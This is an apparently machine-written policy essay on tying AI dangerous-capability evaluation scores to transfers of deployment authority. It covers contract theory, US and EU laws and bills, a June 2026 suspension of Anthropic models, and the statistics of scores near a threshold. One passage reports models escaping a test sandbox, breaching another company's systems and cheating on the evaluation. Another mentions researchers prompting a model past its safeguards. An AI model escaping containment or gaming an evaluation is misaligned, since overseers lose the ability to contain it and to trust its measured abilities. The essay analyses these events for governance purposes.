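# Capability evaluation results as triggers for transferring authority over AI deployment

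## What would it take for a test result to move control over an AI model?

Developers of advanced AI models use dangerous-capability evaluations to test for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the evaluation and decides alone what to do next. Deployment authority is the right to decide whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards a model is released. A law or an agreement can transfer this authority from the developer to another party once an evaluation shows a certain ability. The condition that causes the transfer is the trigger, and the party that gains the authority, such as a regulator, a board or a business partner, is the counterparty.

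A developer and a regulator might agree that release decisions will pass to the regulator if a model can break into a mid-sized company's network and seize its central login server without human help. A year later, the developer finishes a new model. The developer's testers report that the model cannot do this, but the regulator's testers report that it can. The developer complains that the regulator's testers coached the model, and the regulator answers that the developer's testers hardly tried, though both sides may be honest. Launch is three weeks away, and a judge has to decide who controls the model. The judge is the enforcer, the outside body that compels the transfer when the developer disputes it.

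### How the evaluation runs

The tester begins by turning the ability into a task. For the clause above, the task might be to read a secret file on the login server in a replica of a company network, which has forty machines with realistic weaknesses. A language model only produces text, so the tester puts it inside a harness, which is software that runs the model's text as commands, returns the output, records what the model has tried and scores the outcome. The model gets several attempts because its behavior varies between them, each with a limit on time or computing cost. An attempt succeeds if the model reports the contents of the secret file.

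Suppose the model completes the attack in four attempts out of ten, a score of 40 per cent. The developer keeps its authority if the parties have set the threshold at 50 per cent, but loses it if they have set the threshold at 30. People chose the number that counts as "can carry out the attack", and they could reasonably have chosen another, because nothing about the model or the network makes one figure correct.

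Evaluations of biological or chemical risk often measure how much a model helps a person, so testers may compare how people do with and without it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), would extend that comparison to every field. It says an evaluation should establish how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, given the tools and skills the actor already has. By that standard, the clause in the example is badly drafted because it names no actor. A state that already employs skilled hackers would gain little from a model that greatly helped a lone criminal. The primer also says that results vary considerably with the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the user's skill. Differences in elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability, could alone explain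 why the two teams in the example reached opposite answers.

### Promising safeguards and giving up the decision

A transfer of authority differs from the better-known if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and described in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to add them. In his example, the "tripwire" is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer whose model can do this may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained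 model and allow anyone who copies them to run it, so well that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot manage this should not release or even store the model. When Karnofsky wrote, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks along these lines, and sixteen companies had announced that they intended to adopt something similar.

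The Carnegie Endowment primer points out that regulators could enforce such commitments. Even then, the developer builds the safeguards and releases the model once they are in place. Under a transfer of authority, the counterparty decides whether to release the model, hold it back or restrict it to a few vetted users, and the developer can no longer release it just because it believes its safeguards are good enough.

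Someone drafting an if-then commitment has to know in advance roughly what the response to a test result should be. Drafting a transfer of authority only requires naming who will choose the response when the time comes, which is attractive because nobody can foresee the right response to next year's model. However, a transfer gives the developer much more to lose from an adverse result, and much more reason to fight it.

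### What both sides know and neither can prove

Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how people write enforceable agreements, describes the judge's difficulty by distinguishing observable facts from verifiable ones. A fact is observable if both parties know it, whether or not they could prove it to anyone else. It is verifiable if they can prove it to the enforcer at a bearable cost and in time to matter. The usual example is effort. Suppose a firm hires a consultant for a year and seats him next to his manager. By December, both know that he coasted. But he turned up, billed his hours and delivered a report, and no document would show a judge what his best work would have looked like. *Harnessing Litigation by Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2005) summarizes the standard definition, under which a fact is nonverifiable when proving it to a court costs more than the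 contract gains from relying on it.

The same thing can easily happen with a model. At the developer's office, engineers from both sides watch it take over the replica network. The next week the developer updates the model and the harness, and nobody can reproduce the run. Everyone who was there knows what happened, but the judge hears one witness describe the takeover and another say that somebody had left a password in the instructions.

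The launch dispute is worse because even the parties may be unable to observe the AI model's ability. Economic models of this problem commonly assume that the parties know the truth and only the court does not. But a developer learns what its model can do largely by testing it, and if it tested badly, it may sincerely believe something false. The evaluation therefore has to inform the parties as well as convince the judge, and a result good enough to inform the parties may well be too weak to convince the judge.

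Scott and Triantis think the line between verifiable and nonverifiable facts is too crude. Courts rely on proxies that the parties present, such as profits as a sign of effort or market prices as a sign of cost, and in an ordinary civil case they ask only whether the fact is more likely than not. It therefore matters who chooses the proxy, and when. A contract for a widget weighing ten pounds fixes the proxy at the start, while a contract for a widget "of merchantable quality" leaves the court to find one later. Similarly, a trigger of "50 per cent on this replica network" fixes the proxy in advance, while "able to carry out the attack" leaves it to the court. The fixed number is easy for a judge to apply, but it also shows the developer exactly which figure to keep down, much as a teacher whose contract rewards test results will teach to the test. The vague phrase is harder to game but may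 leave everyone unsure for months who controls the model.

This is a good objection, and it means that the judge in the example is not helpless: she can hear experts and weigh what they bring. It helps less with the timing. A commercial court usually awards money after a loss has happened, and money is a tolerable remedy for a bad widget. A ruling on release authority that comes after the release may be worth very little. (Theorists have also proposed "message games", procedures that would draw out of the parties what they both know, though the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2016) observes that real contracts do not contain them.)

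### Why let control follow a signal?

The classic argument comes from finance. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) considers an investor who cares only about financial returns and an entrepreneur who has no money and also values the project for its own sake. *Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) illustrates the conflict with numbers. The entrepreneur receives a tenth of the project's cash, plus satisfaction worth $100 to him if the project continues. If continuing yields $200 less cash than closing, the project should close. The investor would close it, but the entrepreneur would continue, because closing would gain him $20 in cash and lose him satisfaction worth $100. If continuing yields only $80 less, the project should continue, but the investor would still close it. Who should be in control therefore depends on the state of the project.

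The parties would like to write that into the contract, but they cannot. In the model, as Vauhkonen (2003) explains it in *Financial contracts and contingent control rights*, both parties learn how good the project is but cannot prove it to a third party, and the decision ahead is too complex to describe in advance. They can instead write in a publicly verifiable signal that correlates with the project's quality, such as short-term profit, and make control depend on it. Venture-capital contracts do something close to this. Hart cites a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of 213 investments in 119 companies, where investors might gain control of the board if earnings before interest and taxes fell below a set level.

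Much of this carries over to AI. A developer gains revenue and standing from a release, while other people bear much of the harm if someone misuses the model. A regulator who will take the blame for a disaster but get no credit for a useful product has the opposite bias. The same conflict can also arise from a difference of opinion. Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, recalls that he and Aghion first built their model on such a difference, with the entrepreneur more optimistic than the financier. That may be closer to the dispute over the launch, where both sides could want the same outcome but disagree about how dangerous the AI model is. The theory doesn't help set a threshold, though. Bolton considers their model too abstract to be a practical tool, and a later comment on the original article, also titled *An incomplete contracts approach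 to financial contracting*, showed that the article's main result on contingent control needs an additional condition.

A more important difference is that an AI developer would lose control when its model does well on the test. In the venture contracts that Hart describes, founders lose control when the company does badly, so working for higher earnings also protects their position. Hart noticed that a founder who expected to lose his job in a good year might throw money away to make it look like a bad one. The founder would lose something by doing this, but a developer that wants a low score can get one by testing less carefully, which also saves money.

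### From capability to transfer

Four steps must succeed before a model's capability changes who controls it. The capability has to show up in a test, the test has to yield a score, a named person or body has to formally determine that the model has reached the threshold, and authority has to change hands. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would succeed about two times in three.

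The test can overstate or understate a model's capability. A model may succeed only because the replica network has no security staff watching it, or because it contains weaknesses that real companies fixed long ago. A model may also fail only because the testers gave it poor tools. Some of the gap is unavoidable because, as CSIS notes, safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce a classified network or a real crisis. A trigger based on a replica network therefore carries a lot of what insurers call basis risk, the risk that a measured quantity may not match the loss it stands for.

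A test score depends partly on luck. A model that succeeds half the time in the long run is as likely to succeed in four attempts out of ten as in six. Cheating can also corrupt the score. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as summarised by CSIS, the models used a previously unknown vulnerability and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. If a clause transferring control had depended on that evaluation, the score would no longer have measured skill at the set tasks, even though the break-in was better evidence of dangerous ability than many solved exercises. A regulator whose contract specified a fixed score would have had to rely on the corrupted result, whereas a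 vaguer clause would have let it cite the break-in itself.

Even a sound score has no effect until someone acts on it. Someone has to decide which test runs count, whether the version tested is the version going on sale, and what to do about a result one point below the threshold. If the developer holds the scores and also makes these decisions, it can block the transfer of control by delaying them.

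The transfer itself can also fail. A developer that appeals may keep selling the model during the appeal, unless the agreement or the court forbids it. If the developer has already published the weights, the regulator gains authority over a model that nobody can recall. A developer can also get around a clause that names a single model by withdrawing that model and releasing a very similar one.

### What a usable signal needs

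A test result has to be accurate enough to justify transferring control. In Vauhkonen's version of the argument, contracting on a signal may be useful if its correlation with the true state is high enough. How high it must be depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A false positive, in which a harmless model meets the trigger, gives the regulator an unnecessary decision and may delay a useful product. A false negative leaves the developer in charge of a dangerous model. Parties who fear false negatives much more than false positives might sensibly accept a low threshold and many false alarms.

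The test result should also be hard for either the developer or the regulator to manipulate alone. The developer is the more obvious concern because it can test lightly, but a regulator that wanted control could keep adding attempts and hints until the model succeeded once, then treat that success as proof.

The enforcer must be able to check the test result. For a judge, that probably means having complete records, an independent repeat of the test, or a finding from a body whose word she can accept. Venture contracts sometimes rely on such a body. Hart mentions that a founder's share of the cash may rise if the US Food and Drug Administration approves the company's product. A court then only has to confirm the approval, which takes one letter. The agency still has to evaluate the drug, but it has the staff and the trial data to do so.

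The test score has to keep its meaning over time, because the parties may invoke the clause three years after signing it. Fifty per cent on the replica network has to represent roughly the same ability on both dates, but a better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. Both the testing and the court's work also have to finish in time for the result to be useful. Evidence that would persuade a judge after six months of hearings would come too late to affect a launch three weeks away.

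It is difficult to meet all these requirements at once. More attempts make the score more accurate, but the test takes longer. If a published test never changes, the judge has a definite standard to check, but the developer can train the model against it. Testers can make that harder by keeping the tasks secret and replacing them every year, but the regulator then has to show that scoring 50 per cent on this year's tasks is as hard as reaching the 50 per cent set in the contract.

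## Which laws and agreements already tie rights over a model to a test result?

None of the main laws and agreements of 2025 and 2026 works like the clause about the replica network, under which the developer loses the release decision when its model reaches a stated score. The definite legal effects of a test result are small, such as a duty to publish something or early access to the model for officials. Where a government can stop a release, an official or a judge weighs the danger, and test results are only part of the evidence.

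### Rules that leave the decision with the developer

Developers' own safety frameworks link test results to consequences most clearly, through if-then commitments. Each developer sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Nobody outside the company gains a role in the decision, and the company can rewrite the framework.

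California made part of this compulsory with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds and how they test against them. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

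If a developer under SB 53 finds that its model can take over the replica network, it must assess the risk as it promised and disclose a summary. It may then release the model if its own framework permits that. If it misreports the result or ignores its framework, the Attorney General can sue. The judge would compare the developer's conduct with a published document, which is far easier than working out what a model can do. SB 53 avoids much of the verification problem this way, but it enforces whatever thresholds the developer chose.

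### A classified test and a right of access

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), comes closer to a real trigger because officials outside the company run the test. President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

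The wording leaves some doubt about whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold or deciding that a particular model exceeds it. The law firm Ropes & Gray believes the director makes the final determination, and remarks that this gives an intelligence agency a role that might have gone to a civilian one.

A developer gives up little at that point. Through a voluntary framework, it can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The period runs up to the first release to these partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public may get the model later, although news summaries often describe the period as 30 days before release. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes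 "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An adverse determination therefore gives the government a right of access only if the developer consents, and the developer keeps authority over deployment.

The threshold is classified, and the government will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order did not classify the voluntary framework, but a day after the Axios report, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish that either. The companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its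 AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The framework was still unpublished when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when Conner (2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

Because of this secrecy, the government may know the score and the threshold while the developer knows neither. Ropes & Gray warn that developers may be unable to tell in advance whether their models qualify. This differs from the contract models in the previous section, where both parties know the relevant fact and only the court does not.

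Secrecy is harder to defend for the threshold than for the test tasks, since a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export-control rules have for decades published key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computer hardware, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. It proposes that officials publish a similar threshold for AI models. The comparison makes AI testing look a little more exact than it is, because anyone can count the bits in an encryption key, whereas a cyber score depends on the harness and on how hard the tester tried. Still, a published threshold would at least let developers know which standard they were disputing.

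The order sets up no appeal, and section 5(c) says the order creates no right that a party could enforce in court against the government. This matters little as long as a developer who disagrees can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this freedom as a weakness because major developers may stay out. It adds that the criteria may be too narrow, or the review too short to find the risks.

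### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the administration took two models off the market by other means. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on June 12.

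*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay written after Bloomberg published the letter, explains the legal mechanism. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a license for a particular kind of export. This letter required a license before any foreign national, including those living in the United States, could access either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

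The department cited two provisions. 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 deals with military-intelligence uses by users from listed countries, including Russia and China. 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither provision requires a capability evaluation, so the department could act without a threshold or a score.

Both provisions fit the case badly. The letter covered foreign nationals from every country, and the department did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. Under the regulations, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as an export, but a person who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights. The Harvard essay predicts that the department will reply that users can extract a model's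 abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the claim that access counts as release.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the department had used such letters fairly regularly, mostly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The department had never issued one this broad.

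The letter was based on a reported finding rather than a score on a planned evaluation. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the directive to a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

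The report was evidence about safeguards, and the dispute was over whether those in Fable 5 kept ordinary users from using the underlying ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Nobody disputed the ability itself, because Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was better at this than all but the most skilled human experts. A clause that measures only capability would have been triggered before the launch and could not have settled whether the safeguards worked.

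Anthropic contested the finding by trying the same work on other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the Amazon researchers had found a gap in the safeguards that gave an attacker nothing new. CSIS would ask for this kind of comparison between what a person can do with the model and without it. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but it had some outside support. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions at least one security researcher who saw the work and described it as defensive research rather than a jailbreak.

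Who made the determination is less clear. The letter came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the determination rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that no such review had been needed. His answers leave open whether anyone at CAISI had examined the Amazon report before the letter went out. CAISI's researchers later tested both the original safeguards and an improved set, and according to Anthropic they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If they thought that of the original set,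 the case for the suspension looks weak, but this is Anthropic's paraphrase of its regulator's view.

Negotiation ended the suspension. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, which Lutnick confirmed publicly, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1, nineteen days after the letter. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to work with its evaluators. Nobody had stated beforehand what would be enough to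 end the suspension. The license requirement was to last until the bureau sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

The main advantage of this arrangement is speed. Control moved within hours, faster than any court is likely to act, and that might have been very useful if the danger had been real. But a developer who wants to avoid another letter has no test to run or threshold to stay under.

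The episode also makes the June order look less voluntary. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that developers who ignore the order's process now know his bureau can restrict who gets their models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. De Mooy counts two weeks of restricted release, and nobody published a test result that required the restriction.

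### Europe's power to evaluate and recall

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator a comparable power, but with more procedure. Articles 92 and 93 concern general-purpose models, and the strictest duties fall on models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, unless the provider (the Act's word for the developer) can show otherwise. This first step is based on the amount of computation used in training and involves no test of what the model can do.

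Article 92 allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to evaluate a model itself. It can do this to check whether a provider has complied with the Act, if the documents it has obtained don't settle the question. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. The panel can issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, and it can demand access to the model through its programming interface or more directly, including access to source code. A provider therefore cannot avoid an adverse result just by testing its own model lightly.

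Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may ask for mitigation measures if its evaluation of a model has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but the clause on those measures sets no standard of evidence beyond the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". The trigger for a recall is therefore vaguer than the trigger for mitigation, although the EU's general principle of proportionality would make it hard to defend a recall on weaker evidence than mitigation requires.

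A provider that refuses a Commission request under the Act risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider has a right to be heard first, and it can offer commitments that the Commission may make binding. It can also challenge the measure in the EU's courts, though a challenge does not normally suspend it. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2, 2026, so the courts have not had time to settle how much evidence a "serious and substantiated" concern requires.

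### Two American proposals

In its June statement, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. Two proposals would create such a process.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the more developed of the two. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-October, Congress was out of session until after the November elections.

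The trigger in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending", and the definition does not include a test or a score.

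The Commerce Department would license outside assessors, called independent verification organizations, to test models. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain one. If an assessor determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary would then consider whether to issue an emergency order, but could also issue one without a referral.

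The Secretary alone makes the finding. He must consult a new Under Secretary for AI security but does not need her agreement. He must write down the facts and his reasons, and if his department has published relevant methods, he must include a technical assessment that applies them. In an emergency he can postpone nearly all of this. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, binds the developer as soon as it is delivered, and can be issued without warning if the risk is too imminent for notice. It can also go beyond deployment and suspend the model's development and the developer's own internal use of it.

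A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, so the decision may come as late as day 40. The Secretary must hand over the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, though he may have picked the hearing officer. The provisional order lapses on day 45 unless he has replaced it with a final one, which lasts 90 days and which he can renew on a fresh finding. Once there is a final order, the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Until then, judges can hear only constitutional claims. Anthropic's suspension lasted nineteen days, so a provisional order could have covered all of it.

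This changes what the enforcer has to prove. The judge in the launch dispute had to decide whether the model could break into the network. Under the bill, she would instead decide whether the Secretary had acted lawfully and reasonably in thinking the model dangerous. Evidence too weak to settle whether the model could break in might well be enough to show that the Secretary had acted lawfully and reasonably.

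The bill would block some ways around a trigger. A suspension order would normally extend to any modified version of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, so a developer could not usually avoid the order by withdrawing the model and releasing a close relative. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Another letter like the one of June 12 would then be unenforceable unless the department could say it rested on other grounds, such as military espionage.

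The bill would have made Anthropic's June argument harder in one respect, though. It exempts information that is already accessible in a similar form, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model", and Anthropic had argued that other foundation models could do the same work. Anthropic could still have argued that the help was publicly available and so fell outside the definition. The drafters presumably wanted to stop developers from using one dangerous model on the market to justify releasing another.

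The bill would also keep developers' own frameworks, with large developers publishing thresholds, testing against them and deciding on release much as they do under California's SB 53. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53 among the laws whose subject the federal rules would take over.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays an October 16 Politico report based on three people who knew of the effort. The harm thresholds are nearly the same, at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk must again be foreseeable and imminent, and it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess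 developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of this kind would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

The two proposals differ on what happens next. The draft would require the department to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and would bar every other federal agency and officer from suspending one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

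The most important difference here is whether the model stays available during a dispute. The FRONTIER Act keeps it off the market while the parties argue, so the delay hurts the developer. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available until the department had persuaded a judge, and the public would bear the risk in the meantime. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this rule, having just lost two models for nineteen days on verbal evidence, but that doesn't make the rule a bad one. It would, however, require stronger evidence from the evaluation, because the result would have to convince a judge before the model could be withdrawn. That brings back the difficulty of the launch three weeks away.

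### The arrangements compared

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft are proposals, and the June suspension is over. The other rows describe arrangements in force.

| Arrangement | Signal | Who produces it | Who makes the determination | Which right moves | Who may contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks and SB 53 | Capability tests against the developer's own thresholds | Mostly the developer | The developer | None; a finding creates duties to add safeguards, publish and report | California's Attorney General, if the developer breaks its framework or misreports |
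| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmark | Federal agencies, with the NSA in the lead | The NSA director | Government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners, if the developer agrees | The order provides no appeal; a developer can decline to take part |
| June 2026 suspension | Report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon researchers | The Commerce Department | The right to give foreign nationals access; in practice, release to anyone | Litigants in federal court; Anthropic negotiated |
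| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | An evaluation of the model, perhaps after a scientific panel's alert | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | The European Commission | Power to demand mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The provider, before the Commission and then in the EU's courts |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Evidence of imminent catastrophic risk, perhaps an assessor's referral | Licensed assessors or the Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce | Power to suspend or restrict development, release and internal use | The developer, at a hearing, and in court once the order is final |
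| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators' report of an imminent risk of a listed kind | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Power to suspend the model | Presumably the developer, before the judge |

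## How often would chance alone move control to the wrong party?

Suppose the developer and the regulator test the new model on 50 separate hacking tasks, and the regulator takes over if the model completes at least 25. In the long run the model would complete 45 per cent of such tasks, and both sides would call it safe if they knew this. It still has about a 28 per cent chance of completing 25 or more and triggering the transfer. With 500 tasks and the threshold still at half, the chance falls to about 1.4 per cent.

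The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from the long-run rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as the square root of p(1 − p)/n for a pass rate p on n independent tasks. At a pass rate of 45 per cent, it is about 7 percentage points on 50 tasks and 2.2 on 500, so ten times as many tasks reduce it only about threefold. The line is only 5 points above the model's true rate, so on the 50-task test the model will often cross it by chance.

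### Where the luck comes from

Some of the chance error in a score comes from the choice of tasks. A model may be good at cracking passwords and bad at moving between machines, and a test that happens to contain many password tasks will overstate its overall ability. The rest comes from the model, which can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. The choice of tasks then causes a third of the variance (the square of the standard error), and run-to-run variation causes two thirds. Running every task six times and averaging the results removes five ninths of the variance, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds.

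Real tasks may be less uniform in difficulty. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research nonprofit METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. When tasks split like this, most of the chance variation in the score comes from which tasks the tester picked, so rerunning the same tasks reduces it much less.

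Run-to-run variation is large enough to matter near a threshold. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks, changing nothing between runs. The gap between an agent's best and worst run was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. One agent averaged 23.9 per cent, with a low of 21.4 and a high of 26.4, so a threshold of 25 per cent would have moved control after some runs but not others. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and these small differences grew into different strategies. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the most variation on complex tasks spanning several applications. Such tasks, like an attack on a company network, involve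 more decisions that an agent can get wrong.

The amount of chance error in a score depends on how the clause is worded. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the contract names 50 particular tasks, the choice of tasks introduces no error, and enough reruns will measure the score precisely. If the contract is about the ability to attack company networks, the 50 tasks are only a sample of the possible ones, so the uncertainty interval has to be wider. A precisely worded clause therefore makes the score easier to measure and is easier for the judge to apply, but the score is weaker evidence about the danger that worried the parties.

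All this assumes that the tasks are independent, but related tasks provide less information than the same number of independent ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared two ways of assembling 100 school mathematics problems. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

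According to a formula from survey statistics, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ when tasks come in groups of m and results in the same group have correlation ρ. Suppose the regulator's 50 tasks come from ten replica networks, with five tasks on each and a correlation of 0.5. The variance triples, and the test is about as precise as one with 17 independent tasks. The loss of precision was much smaller in Qiu's data, where programming tasks from the same software project were only weakly related and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 chosen at random.

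Results from a test with very few sources also look more precise than they are. Qiu calculated 95 per cent intervals by resampling the projects in the test. The intervals contained the true score only about half the time with two projects, and never with one. Similarly, evaluators who use a single replica network can't measure how much results vary between networks. Qiu recommends using earlier results from other models to supply some of that information.

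### Two real measurements near a line

In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI had tested whether the Anthropic model could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, a task AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of the model had finished it in six of ten attempts.

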